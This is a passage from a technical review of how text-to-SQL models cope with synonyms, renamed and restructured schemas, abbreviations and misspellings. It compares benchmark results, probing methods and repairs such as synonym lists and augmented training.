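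| Llama3-8B | 69.3 | 62.6 | 6.7 |
| VCoT-SQL | 88.0 | 80.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 74.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 74.2 | 8.7 |
| OmniSQL | 86.2 | 77.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.3 | 71.3 | 11.0 |
| XiYanSQL-7B | 86.9 | 75.7 | 11.2 |
| CodeS | 85.4 | 73.8 | 11.6 |

These are execution accuracies, so one can't subtract them from the 2021 figures to measure progress.

Chance is unlikely to explain the drops. GPT-4-turbo's 6.3-point drop amounts to about 65 questions, and even the least favorable split of changed answers gives a McNemar statistic above 10. Chance could much more easily explain a difference of a point or so between two models' drops.

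Synonyms also change the ranking. CodeS, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the training questions of Spider and BIRD (a harder benchmark with larger databases), beats GPT-4-turbo by 1.6 points on Spider but trails it by 3.7 on Spider-Syn. Some of what CodeS learned in training therefore seems to depend on questions that repeat the schema's words. But fine-tuning on Spider doesn't necessarily have this effect. Zhang and colleagues' system, VCoT-SQL, was also trained on Spider and BIRD and has the highest score in both columns.

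### Changing the database, the question or the query

Zhang and colleagues also ran VCoT-SQL on all 17 test sets of Dr.Spider, using three different base models. Each cell gives the average execution accuracy before and after the change:

| Base model | Database changed | Question changed | Query changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 86.2 → 69.6 | 85.8 → 74.2 | 84.3 → 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.0 → 72.5 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 85.7 → 81.7 |
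| XiYanSQL-7B | 87.0 → 73.5 | 87.3 → 76.6 | 86.6 → 84.2 |

In the last column, the question asks for something slightly different, such as another number or the opposite sort order, so the correct query changes too. The words for tables and columns still match the schema, and the models lose only 2.0 to 4.0 points. They lose 9.9 to 11.6 points when only the question changes and 12.5 to 16.6 when only the database does. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large losses to errors in schema linking, which fits this pattern.

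However, the averages don't isolate the effect of synonyms. Only one of the three database sets renames columns with synonyms. Another abbreviates the names, and the third changes how the database represents its data. The question sets are just as mixed, and include the control paraphrases that keep the original words for columns.

### The strongest models of 2026

All of the models above are either small or at least two years old. For stronger models, the evidence is less direct.

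Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 only to check and correct the queries of a 7-billion-parameter model. On its own, the small model scored 85.3 percent on Spider and 77.6 on Spider-Syn. With GPT-5.4's corrections it scored 86.3 and 79.3, so the gap narrowed only from 7.7 points to 7.0. If most of the extra errors on Spider-Syn came from the small model failing to link words like "nation" to names like `country`, GPT-5.4 should have corrected many of them. It may have accepted wrong queries because they looked plausible. An earlier filter, which relies partly on a small model, removes columns that seem irrelevant and may have removed the right one. Or the remaining questions may not have a clear answer.

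In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could inspect the tables and try up to eight queries before answering. They report that its accuracy on BIRD questions held up after they changed every name in the databases. This is the best evidence that a current frontier model does not depend on familiar names. However, the agent could also see sample rows and column descriptions, which gave it other ways to find the right column.

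Memon and colleagues also found that Opus had memorized much of the test material. Without seeing any schema, it reproduced between 48 and 92 percent of the reference queries word for word, depending on the benchmark. One benchmark, Spider-Realistic, takes its queries from the same development set as Spider-Syn, so a Spider-Syn score for Opus would be hard to interpret. If the model recognized a question despite the synonym, it could recall the query, including the right column names. If it recognized only the original wording, the drop would look larger than it should.

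To rule out memorization, Memon and colleagues wrote 227 questions about databases published after Opus's training data ended. Opus answered 97.4 percent correctly, so it doesn't need to have seen a database before to answer questions about it. But this test did not compare each question with a version that used synonyms.

### The same data in different tables

A database designer chooses how to divide the data into tables as well as what to call them. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, kept the questions and the data fixed and changed only this division. They started from a diagram of the things in a domain and the relations between them. For a social media service, the diagram includes accounts, some of which belong to creators, some of whom are streamers. One schema puts all accounts in a single table with a column for the type, and another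 gives each type its own table. They generated ten such schemas, asked four language models the same 15 questions about each, and checked whether the results agreed. They then did the same for a retail business, using newer versions of some models. This table shows how often two schemas led to the same result, in percent:

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6 | 88.7 |
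| Claude | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek | 33.9 | 47.4 |

These figures measure agreement, and accuracy can be considerably higher because one wrong result is enough to make a pair disagree. If errors on different schemas are independent and two wrong results never match, a model with accuracy *p* produces results that agree at a rate of *p*². Claude's 82.2 percent in the retail domain would then correspond to an accuracy of about 91 percent, and GPT's 69.3 percent to about 83 percent.

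Some disagreements are clear errors. When Kanchinadam and colleagues asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude's query for one schema didn't filter by content type, so it counted about 2,000 records that weren't live streams. On another schema, a query looked for creators in the table of streamers and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

Others come from ambiguity in the question. "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" can reasonably be answered with or without the streams that have no clips. Claude included them for one schema and left them out for another. The retail questions were less ambiguous, which probably explains part of the higher agreement there.

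Chance also plays a role. DeepSeek wrote two different queries for one question even though the relevant tables had the same structure in both schemas. The study compares only one query per question and schema, without the repeated runs on a single schema that would have shown how common this is.

When the researchers gave the models the original diagram and an explanation of how the tables implement it, overall disagreement in the retail domain fell to about 10 percent. Many of the errors were therefore caused by missing information about the design, and knowing more synonyms would not have prevented them. A model has to work out that "creator" covers more accounts than "streamer", or that a table mixes two kinds of record, whether or not the question repeats the schema's words.

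*EvoSchema* compares renaming and restructuring more directly. In the setting where changes did the most damage, renaming tables lowered the score for choosing the right tables from 89.8 to 88.8 out of 100. Splitting tables lowered it to 72.0, and adding new ones lowered it to 57.9. Renaming columns lowered the score for choosing the right columns from 80.7 to 76.5.

### Abbreviated and meaningless names

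Company databases are often large, and many of their column names are not English words. *EGREFINE* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that represent such databases. Spider 2.0 has schemas with more than 1,000 columns and domain-specific abbreviations. BEAVER comes from real data warehouses, and the version used in *EGREFINE* has 88 questions about four databases with 1,439 columns in total.

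Abbreviations alone do fairly little harm to a recent model. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B with three prompting methods on the Dr.Spider set that turns names like `country` into `cntry`, and execution accuracy fell by 1.9, 3.7 and 4.2 points. An abbreviation usually keeps enough letters for a model to guess the word. *Columbo* (2025), a system that uses language models to expand abbreviated column names, got 87.6 to 93.3 percent right on real names from non-public data.

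Other names don't contain their meaning in any form. One BIRD database has columns named `A3`, `A12` and `A16`. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) gives an example from chemistry, where a column called `label` records whether a molecule is carcinogenic. "Label" is an ordinary English word, but no dictionary connects it with cancer. The system described in the paper looked for `'-'` where the right value was `'+'`, but it wrote the correct query when the column was named `carcinogenic_flag`.

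*Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) removes the meaning of every name in the schema. On 1,082 questions about 11 Spider databases, this lowered a language model's execution accuracy from 92 to 42 percent, a far larger loss than the 6 to 12 points that Zhang and colleagues found with synonyms. Both changes remove the exact match, but synonyms leave the schema names meaningful. The difference suggests that newer models get much of their accuracy from what names mean. Its size is only a rough guide, because the models differ and Helwig removed every name, while Spider-Syn changes about one expression per question.

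Helwig concludes that the bottleneck in company databases is the quality of the documentation, not the language model. This is surely right for meaningless names, since even a competent new employee would have to ask someone what a column called `A12` meant. Failures on such names are therefore weak evidence that a model depends on exact words.

BIRD includes hints written by experts that explain, for example, which value of a column the question refers to. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding these hints raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 12.7 to 23.5 points, several times the drop that abbreviations caused for the same model on Dr.Spider.

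On BEAVER, Qwen3.5-27B got only 3 to 8 percent of the questions right. Wang and colleagues blame the length of the queries more than the names. The median reference query has 3,312 characters and joins tables four times, compared with about 150 characters in BIRD. They also renamed unclear columns in BEAVER, and accuracy didn't change for two of the three prompting methods. But they renamed only four, and the reference queries use none of them, so the experiment can't show whether better names would help.

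Scores on Spider 2.0 depend heavily on the model and the system around it. *ProSPy* (2026) reached 60.2 percent on one version of the benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, and 41.3 percent with DeepSeek V3.2. Kanchinadam and colleagues report that the best score on the leaderboard was 96.7 percent by May 2026. The best systems can therefore handle large schemas with abbreviated names, although these scores don't measure how much the names still affect accuracy.

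### How much of the problem scale has solved

Text-to-SQL systems now handle synonyms much better than they did in 2021. In earlier tests by Chang and colleagues, RAT-SQL lost 21.2 points of execution accuracy and PICARD lost 13.8 on Dr.Spider's paraphrases with column synonyms. By the same measure, every model in the Spider-Syn results from Zhang and colleagues lost less than either. The two tests use different questions, but the direction of change is clear.

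Model size is a poor explanation for this improvement. On Spider-Syn, Llama3-8B lost about 10 percent of its original score and GPT-4o, presumably a far larger model, lost about 9 percent. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scored the same on Spider-Syn. The improvement more likely comes from pretraining on more text and from reading the question and schema together, and small models now benefit from both.

The remaining gap is small enough that faulty test items could account for much of it. GPT-4-turbo's net loss of 65 questions is 7.5 percent of the 873 that Spider-Syn changed. It is much easier to believe that 7.5 percent of the replacements are invalid than that 24 percent are, which is the share needed to explain a 20-point drop. The approved pairs do include doubtful ones, such as "State" for "country".

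Invalid items can't explain the differences between models, because every model answered the same questions. CodeS lost about 120 questions, 55 more than GPT-4-turbo. Even if invalid replacements caused all of GPT-4-turbo's losses and an equal number of CodeS's, CodeS would still have failed on 55 questions that another model could handle.

Some of the loss may come from rewording in general. In *SPENCE*, even the mildest paraphrases lowered accuracy on Spider, but on SParC, another text-to-SQL benchmark, the first one to three paraphrases made little difference. If models have memorized Spider's wording, as *SPENCE* suggests, any edit to a Spider question would lower accuracy by a few points, whether or not it removed a shared word.

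On the other hand, the gap looks smaller than it is because execution accuracy counts a wrong query as correct if it happens to return the right result, and because Spider's schemas are small. When a user's question contains an unfamiliar word and the model has to choose from a thousand columns, it could fail more often than the Spider-Syn results suggest.

Based on the published figures, GPT-4-turbo may have almost no real difficulty with common synonyms, or it may lose somewhat more than 6 points. Several of the 7-billion-parameter models still have a real weakness. The databases that Memon and colleagues used would be good for testing the frontier models, because Opus can't have memorized the queries and already answers nearly all of the original questions. Someone would need to write a synonym version of each question and have readers check it without seeing the original.

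## Finding what caused the drop

Replacing "singers" with "vocalists" removes the exact match with the table `singer`, but it also makes other changes that could each lower a model's accuracy. "Vocalists" is a rarer word, and the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may split it in an unhelpful way. The new word may also fit another table equally well. If Spider was in the model's training data, the original question may have been easy only because the model had memorized it.

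These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model relied on the shared word | Accuracy recovers if the database uses the new word too |
| The new word is rare | Accuracy stays low even if the database uses the new word |
| The tokenizer splits the new word badly | The losses are largest for words that split into odd pieces |
| The new question is ambiguous | Human readers also choose another table or column |
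| The model memorized the original | Other kinds of rewording also lower accuracy, but less so on new databases |

The best evidence that rare words alone can substantially lower a model's accuracy comes from *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite mathematical word problems, ten times in common words and ten times in less common ones. For each problem they kept the versions with the highest and lowest geometric mean word frequency, and three annotators rejected any pair that did not keep the original meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5 percent of the remaining problems, about 740, when they were written in common words and 63.6 percent when they were written in rare ones. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B also scored about 8 percentage points lower on the rare wording.

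These problems have no schema, so the losses can't come from failing to match a schema name. Recent models also lose about 8 points on Spider-Syn. But the rewriting made words rarer throughout each problem, whereas Spider-Syn usually replaces one expression with a fairly common one. The versions in common words may also be closer to the original problems, which the models may have memorized. Rarity therefore probably accounts for less than 8 points of the loss on Spider-Syn.

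The effects of rarity and tokenization are hard to separate, because tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that language models give sentences steadily lower probabilities as the words get rarer. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports a sharp fall in accuracy from frequent to rare words on a test of sentence pairs, but notes that tokenization can change the effect. For example, if a tokenizer separates "cat" from its plural ending, a model may detect a grammatical error without recognizing the word.

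A researcher can separate a lost match from a difficult word by changing the question and the database independently. The accuracies in this example are invented:

| | Table named `singer` | Table named `vocalist` |
|---|---|---|
| Question says "singers" | 80 | 70 |
| Question says "vocalists" | 68 | 78 |

An ordinary synonym test compares 80 with 68, a drop of 12 points. The two combinations that match average 79 and the two that don't average 69, so the mismatch accounts for 10 points of the drop. The questions with "singers" average 75 and those with "vocalists" average 73, so the harder word accounts for the other 2. If the model had memorized the original question and its query, only the original combination would have a high score.

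Reading the models' incorrect queries is a quick first check for ambiguity. If several unrelated models replace the expected column with the same other column, the new word may fit that column better, and people who haven't seen the original question should judge the item.

### Scores for each part of the query

Scoring each part of the query separately needs no new model runs. Gan and colleagues (2021) did this for RAT-SQL with BERT, trained on Spider. These are F1 scores:

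| Part of the query | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT` | 0.910 | 0.699 | 0.211 |
| `SELECT`, ignoring functions such as `avg` | 0.926 | 0.712 | 0.214 |
| `WHERE` | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.057 |
| `GROUP BY` | 0.816 | 0.553 | 0.263 |
| `ORDER BY` | 0.831 | 0.768 | 0.063 |
| `INTERSECT`, `UNION` and `EXCEPT` | 0.550 | 0.344 | 0.206 |
| SQL keywords | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.021 |

The model still produced nearly the same keywords, so it usually identified the right kind of query. Its errors came from filling in names. In `SELECT`, the drop is about the same whether or not the score includes functions such as `avg`, so the columns must account for nearly all of it. `INTERSECT`, `UNION` and `EXCEPT` combine two whole queries, and the low score there probably comes from wrong names inside those queries.

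`WHERE` clauses also contain column names, but their score fell much less. This is probably because RAT-SQL can also find a column through a database value mentioned in the question, and Spider-Syn left nearly all value words unchanged.

Memorization probably doesn't explain this pattern, because BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and RAT-SQL on other databases. But the scores can't show whether the cause was a lost match or a word that is rare, badly split or ambiguous, since any of these would mainly cause errors in choosing names.

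### Rewording a question but keeping the schema words

Memorization is a serious possibility for current models. *SPENCE* tests for it on four benchmarks by rewording the questions while keeping the words that match the schema. The test needs only the models' outputs.

For each question, GPT-5 receives the schema and the reference query and writes ten paraphrases. A program then turns the original question and each paraphrase into trees that show which words depend on which, and counts how many words it must insert, delete or replace to turn one tree into the other. For example, changing "How many singers do we have?" to "How many singers are recorded in the database?" keeps the branch for "how many singers", replaces "do" and "have", and adds "in the database". The program ranks the paraphrases from closest to most distant, and a filter removes those whose overall vectors differ too much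 from the original's.

*SPENCE* compares accuracy at each rank with accuracy on the originals of the same questions, for six models including GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and LLaMA-3.1-405B. It summarizes the trend with Kendall's τ:

```text
τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
```

Ten ranks form 45 pairs. If accuracy is lower at the more distant rank in every pair, τ is −1, and if there is no trend, it is about 0. The averages across the six models are:

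| Benchmark | Released | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

Accuracy on BIRD, unlike on Spider, stayed close to its original level at every rank, and most models gained slightly at first. For five of the six models, the uncertainty interval for τ on BIRD includes zero. *SPENCE* interprets this difference between the benchmarks as a sign that models have seen more of the older ones. The size of the losses matters as well as τ, because τ would be −1 even if accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point at each rank.

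Several checks support the claim that sentence structure causes the decline on Spider. The paraphrases have similar lengths at all ranks. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy declines with rank even among paraphrases that share a similar proportion of words with the original. When LLaMA-4 Maverick wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy still fell from 77.1 percent on the originals to 69.1 percent at rank 10. Annotators judged more than 85 percent of 300 paraphrases equivalent to the originals, with no clear trend by rank, so invalid paraphrases could explain part of the loss at any rank but probably not why the loss grows with rank.

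The researchers also inspected failures by hand and found no broken schema links. In one example, the question was about the "unique countries" of singers over 20. The model chose the right table and column but left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes duplicates. Another published failure came from a faulty paraphrase. The original question requested a list, but the paraphrase began "From how many unique countries", so the model was correct to return a count.

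The comparison with BIRD is weaker evidence for memorization than it looks. *SPENCE* acknowledges that the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and style. Some of the BIRD paraphrases also reveal part of the answer. One original question refers to the "Elementary School District", but several of its paraphrases ask for schools with "a DOC value of 52", which is the exact condition in the reference query. GPT-5 had access to that query when it wrote the paraphrases. Such hints could offset the harm from unfamiliar wording and might explain the small gains.

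Whatever caused the losses on Spider, subtracting them from the 6 to 12 points that Zhang and colleagues measured on Spider-Syn would not isolate the effect of synonyms, because replacing one expression changes a sentence far less than the most distant paraphrases do.

### Training without the matching feature

If a system has a built-in matching feature, the direct test is to remove it. Gan and colleagues (2023) trained several versions of RAT-SQL with and without the feature, using Spider's original questions. One version uses a single encoder for the question and schema, one uses BERT, and one uses GAP, a related pretrained model. The table gives exact set match accuracy in percent:

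| Version | Feature | Spider | Spider-Syn | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | with | 62.7 | 33.9 | 28.8 |
| Basic | without | 51.9 | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Single encoder | with | 62.2 | 32.1 | 30.1 |
| Single encoder | without | 58.4 | 42.6 | 15.8 |
| BERT | with | 69.7 | 48.2 | 21.5 |
| BERT | without | 69.3 | 52.7 | 16.6 |
| GAP | with | 71.8 | 54.6 | 17.2 |
| GAP | without | 71.7 | 58.7 | 13.0 |

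Every version did better on Spider-Syn without the feature, by 4.1 to 10.5 points. A one-point difference would mean little, because training varies from run to run and Gan and colleagues report only the best results, but these gains are much larger. A change in the network's design can't explain them, because the two models in each pair differ only in the feature. Faulty synonyms can't explain them either, since both models answered the same questions. Removing the feature also helped all four versions on both of the worst-case synonym sets.

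A narrower gap can be misleading because it may partly reflect worse results on the original questions. Those worse results accounted for 10.8 of the 16 points by which the gap shrank in the basic version. The single-encoder version is a better example of a real improvement, because it lost 3.8 points on Spider and gained 10.5 on Spider-Syn.

With BERT, removing the feature barely hurt performance on Spider. The gap shrank from 21.5 to 16.6 points, so by this measure the explicit feature accounts for 4.9 points, less than a quarter of the drop. Exact matching may still cause some of the remaining 16.6 points, because BERT can detect shared words without the feature. Removing the feature therefore measures dependence on the feature, which is only one form of dependence on shared words.

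Without pretraining, a model can depend much more heavily on the feature, as GNN did. Its accuracy on the original questions was 47.6 percent when trained with the feature and 24.9 percent when trained without it. The lower figure is close to the 23.6 percent that GNN with the feature scored on Spider-Syn. When Gan and colleagues added BERT, removing the feature lowered GNN's accuracy only from 49.3 to 47.1 percent.

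In the BERT version, the feature may still help with column names of several words. When Gan and colleagues removed it, the number of questions with errors in these names rose from 53 to 65, while the number with errors in single-word names fell from 37 to 34. These are small differences between single trained models, so the evidence is weak.

### Misspelled names and the tokenizer

Gan and colleagues also tested the same models on misspelled schema names, leaving the questions unchanged. In set T1, a program inserted a random letter somewhere before the end of every schema word longer than five letters. In T2, it added the letter at the end. For example, `singer` could become `sinkger` in T1 and `singerk` in T2. T3 is like T1 but misspells only the most frequent schema words, which is closer to real use.

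| Version | Feature | Spider | T1: letter inside | T2: letter at end | T3: frequent words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | with | 69.7 | 30.9 | 54.8 | 63.2 |
| BERT | without | 69.3 | 32.3 | 66.2 | 63.0 |
| GAP | with | 71.8 | 48.1 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| GAP | without | 71.7 | 53.4 | 67.6 | 68.6 |

T1 and T2 break exact matches for the same words, so the large difference between them must come from how the models process the misspelled names. BERT's tokenizer can often split `singerk` into "singer" and an extra piece, but it is likely to split `sinkger` into fragments unrelated to singing. Without the matching feature, the BERT version lost only 3.1 points on T2 but 37 on T1. Bad tokenization can therefore do more damage than the synonyms in Spider-Syn did.

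T2 also shows the feature's effect more clearly. On T2, the BERT version lost 14.9 points with the feature and 3.1 without it. That 11.8-point difference is more than twice the 4.9 points estimated from Spider-Syn. One reason is probably that T2 breaks more matches. Another is that a model without the feature can still recognize nearly all the names in T2, so almost every failure caused by the feature shows up in the comparison. On Spider-Syn, the model without the feature may fail on the same question because it doesn't connect the synonym with the name.

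The basic version of RAT-SQL scored only 23.9 percent on T1 and 26.4 percent on T2. GloVe gives it the same vector for every unknown spelling, so the position of the extra letter hardly matters. Gan and colleagues also made sets with deleted and swapped letters. These contain fewer unknown words, and the basic version scored a little higher on them (29.0 and 28.6 percent).

Tokenization is easy to check in an ordinary synonym test. A researcher can run the replacement words through the model's tokenizer and compare the drop for words that stay whole with the drop for words that split. If the two drops are similar, tokenization is probably not the main cause.

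### Comparing vectors inside the model

Most current models have no matching feature to remove, so researchers look for signs of word matching in the vectors that a model computes. Rizwan and colleagues use groups of three sentences. One of their examples is:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original (*s*) | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. |
| Paraphrase (*p*) | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |
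| Distractor (*w*) | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. |

The distractor shares almost all of its words with the original but has a different meaning. If a model's vectors represent meaning, the original should be closer to the paraphrase. The researchers compute a vector for each sentence at every layer, either by averaging the vectors of its tokens or by taking the last one, and scale it to length 1. The success rate at a layer is the share of triplets for which

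```text
dist(s, p) < min( dist(s, w), dist(p, w) )
```

The original and its paraphrase must therefore be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the distances were random, this would happen about a third of the time. A rate well below that would mean that shared words affect the distances more than shared meaning does.

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 before and after instruction tuning. They also tested two embedding models, which are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For Llama and Gemma, the success rate with averaged vectors often dips in the middle layers and then recovers. Instruction tuning barely changes the rate up to the middle of the network. In later layers, the rate rises faster in the tuned models, but many failures remain.

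The embedding models were nearly perfect on triplets that differ mainly in a person or thing, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from" and "Andrew Durante is originally from". They did much worse when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation, as in the motorcycle example. A high score on the first kind of test does not show that a model can handle the second.

A second measurement, the token-identity probe, tests how easily one can recover a word from its vector at a given layer. The researchers keep the language model fixed and train a simple linear transformation:

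```text
z = W·h + b
```

Here *h* is the vector at that layer, and *W* and *b* are learned. The probe compares *z* with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary and predicts the most similar one. In the first layers it identifies most tokens correctly. Its accuracy falls to a low point around the middle of the network, partly recovers, and falls again near the end.

The middle layers fail most often on the triplets, even though the identity of each word is hardest to recover there. This would not be expected if the failures were a sign that the vectors mainly store words. The same layers also do poorly on many tests of meaning, so they may fail partly because they represent meaning badly. Rizwan and colleagues therefore interpret the triplets using both the probe and the tests of meaning.

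One could build similar triplets for schema linking, such as "How many singers do we have", the same question about vocalists, and the same question about concerts. But the result wouldn't settle why a model wrote the wrong query, because a model doesn't choose a table by measuring the distance between whole sentences. It could place two sentences close together because they share words and still use the one word that differs correctly when it writes the query. Rizwan and colleagues say that their probes don't establish a causal mechanism.

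### Attention maps and attribution scores

An attention map shows how strongly a model connects each word with each schema name, so it seems more relevant to how the model chose a table. Gan and colleagues (2023) show three maps for the BERT version of RAT-SQL. With the matching feature on, the table `singer` connects most strongly to the word "singer". When they switched the feature off in the same trained model, that connection became much weaker, and other tables became visibly connected to the word. This is good evidence that the feature affects attention in that example.

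In the third map, which comes from a model trained without the feature, `singer` is strongly connected to the whole sentence as well as to the word. Gan and colleagues point out that training rewards the model only for choosing the right schema items, whichever words it uses to find them. A correct link can therefore produce a spread-out map, because earlier layers may already have passed information about singers to the other words.

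Another of their examples needs the tables `airports` and `flights`. Two versions of RAT-SQL got it right. In one, the attention for `flights` points to the relevant words, but in the other it points to no particular word and looks much like the attention for `airlines`, a table the model didn't use. The second model's attention map therefore helps very little in explaining why it chose `flights`.

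With large language models, researchers also have to choose which attention head's map to look at. Song and colleagues found that the quality of the column ranking varies sharply between heads. They used 400 questions with known answers to select the best head for each model, and for Qwen3.5-9B the same head was best on all three of their benchmarks. A map from another head might show nothing, and researchers who look through many heads will probably find one that seems to confirm whatever theory they have. Song and colleagues treat attention as "an operational rather than causal signal".

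Attribution scores estimate how much each word contributed to an output. A simple version deletes a word and measures how far the probability of `singer` falls. If deleting "singers" lowers it a lot, the model used that word, but it could have used the spelling or the meaning. Comparing the score for "singers" with the score for "vocalists" in the reworded question is more informative. If deleting "vocalists" makes no difference, the model wasn't using the word. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the missing match, the word's rarity or its tokenization, and deleting a noun leaves an odd question that may affect the model in other ways.

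### Switching off attention heads

Changing the model's internal calculations and watching the output gives stronger evidence than a map. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did this for copying words from earlier in a text. They found two largely separate groups of attention heads in Llama-2-7B, one that copies exact tokens and another that carries the meaning of whole words.

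To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on a prompt that contained a repeated sequence and on a scrambled prompt with no repetition. They then transferred the output of one head at a time from the first run to the second. They counted a head as a token copier if this raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence, and as a concept copier if it raised the probability of a later piece of a real word.

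They then switched off the top heads in each group by replacing their outputs with average values, and gave the model lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms. Without the concept heads, the model became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy exactly. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy ordinary English words after losing either group. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

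A text-to-SQL model could also connect "singers" to `singer` through either the shared word or its meaning, and give the same answer to the original question either way. Switching off the token heads would help to tell the two apart. If the model still selected `singer`, it would be able to link the two by meaning. If it selected other tables even for the original question, it was probably relying on the shared word.

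Such an experiment has to measure the choice of table separately from the writing of its name. With 32 token heads switched off, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it should have copied, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a piece of Python code in a different form. A text-to-SQL model with its token heads off might pick the right table and then write `vocalist`, so the query would fail for a reason unrelated to linking. Giving the model a numbered list of tables and comparing the probabilities of the numbers would avoid this.

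## Judging whether a repair removed the dependence

A repaired model can score higher on a synonym test because it has learned to connect "vocalists" with `singer` by meaning, or because someone has put a matching word back where the model can find it. Either repair helps a user who types "vocalists", but only a model that has learned the meaning will also handle "performers". To tell which has happened, one has to test the model on words that the repair did not use.

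### Putting the missing word back

Gan and colleagues (2021) tried a repair that leaves the model untouched. They gave every table and column a list of alternative names and let a program choose which name to show the model. They call this multi-annotation selection:

```text
for each table or column in the schema:
    look for its listed names in the question
    if one of them appears: show the model that name
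    otherwise:              show the model the original name
```

If the list for `singer` includes "vocalist" and someone asks how many vocalists there are, the model is given a database with a table called `vocalist`. RAT-SQL picks an item from the schema, so a program can then write that item's original name in the finished query.

Gan and colleagues made one set of lists from the synonyms in Spider-Syn and another from the nearest GloVe word vectors. They also tried training on questions with replaced words. The table gives exact set match accuracy, in percent, for RAT-SQL with BERT. The last two columns show results on the worst-case sets.

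| Repair | Spider | Spider-Syn | GloVe set | BERT-Attack set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 48.8 |
| Lists from Spider-Syn | 67.4 | 62.6 | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| Lists from GloVe | 68.7 | 56.0 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
| Training on Spider-Syn | 67.8 | 59.9 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Training on BERT-Attack replacements | 68.7 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| Training on GloVe replacements | 48.7 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 33.8 |

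The lists from Spider-Syn recovered 14.4 of the 21.5 points lost to synonyms. The model and the questions stayed the same, so only the names in the schema can explain the recovery. Rare or badly tokenized words can't account for these 14.4 points, because the questions still contained the same words. The recovery is strong evidence that the missing match caused most of the drop.

An accuracy gain from adding the lists is weaker evidence about which part of the model needed the match. In the 2023 study, Gan and colleagues gave the same lists to a version without the matching feature, and its accuracy on Spider-Syn rose from 52.7 to 58.9 percent. A repeated word is easier to link even for a model that compares learned vectors. But this gain was less than half as large as the original model's, so much of the original model's benefit probably came through the feature.

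The lists from Spider-Syn didn't help with words that weren't on them, because the program shows the model the original schema if none of the listed names appears in the question. The lists can also do harm when a question uses a listed word with another meaning. For example, Spider-Syn sometimes uses "State" for `country`, so a question about American states could make the program rename the wrong item. Such false matches probably explain why accuracy fell by 2.3 points on Spider and 3.8 on the GloVe set.

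With the GloVe lists, accuracy on the GloVe set rose to 61.2 percent, but the same word vectors had supplied both the lists and the test. Gan and colleagues say they meant these pairings to show an ideal case. Testing the GloVe lists on Spider-Syn, where the students chose the words, gives a fairer estimate. The gain there was 7.8 points instead of 23.2. GNN and IRNet showed the same pattern. With lists made from Spider-Syn's own words, GNN gained 14.6 points on Spider-Syn and lost 2.5 on the GloVe set.

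A list can still be a good product decision. Furnas and colleagues recommended long lists of alternative names in 1987, and a company that logs its users' questions can find out which words to include. It should expect to keep adding words as long as new users arrive.

### Training on substituted questions

Training can in principle help a model handle synonyms that nobody listed. Gan and colleagues used BERT-Attack to replace schema words in Spider's training questions, added the altered questions to the training data, trained the model, and repeated the process. The model lost 1.0 point on Spider and gained 10.3 on Spider-Syn, although it had never trained on the students' synonyms in Spider-Syn. A model trained on Spider-Syn itself did only 1.4 points better, even though that dataset's training and development questions share many replacements.

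The same model's larger gain on the GloVe set, from 38.0 to 55.7 percent, is weaker evidence of robustness because a program had selected those questions for the original model's failure on them. A retrained model makes somewhat different mistakes, so it would get some of these questions right even if it were no more robust.

The lists can also be used to measure how much a trained model still depends on the match. Before the extra training, putting Spider-Syn's words into the schema added 14.4 points on Spider-Syn. After training on BERT-Attack replacements it added only 3.7, and after training on Spider-Syn only 3.0, so the trained models had lost most of their dependence on these words. False matches from the lists lowered the score by about two points in each case, so restoring the match probably adds a little more than these figures show. Removing the matching feature improves results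 further, raising the Spider-Syn score of a model trained on both Spider and Spider-Syn from 58.0 to 60.4 percent.

Training on GloVe replacements lowered accuracy on Spider's unchanged questions by 21 points. Even on the GloVe set, the model did worse than the original, which had not been trained on synonyms. Gan and colleagues conjecture that the training examples contradicted each other. BERT may place a bad replacement such as "trajectory" far from `courses`, so some examples would train the model to choose the schema item most similar to the user's word, while others would train it not to.

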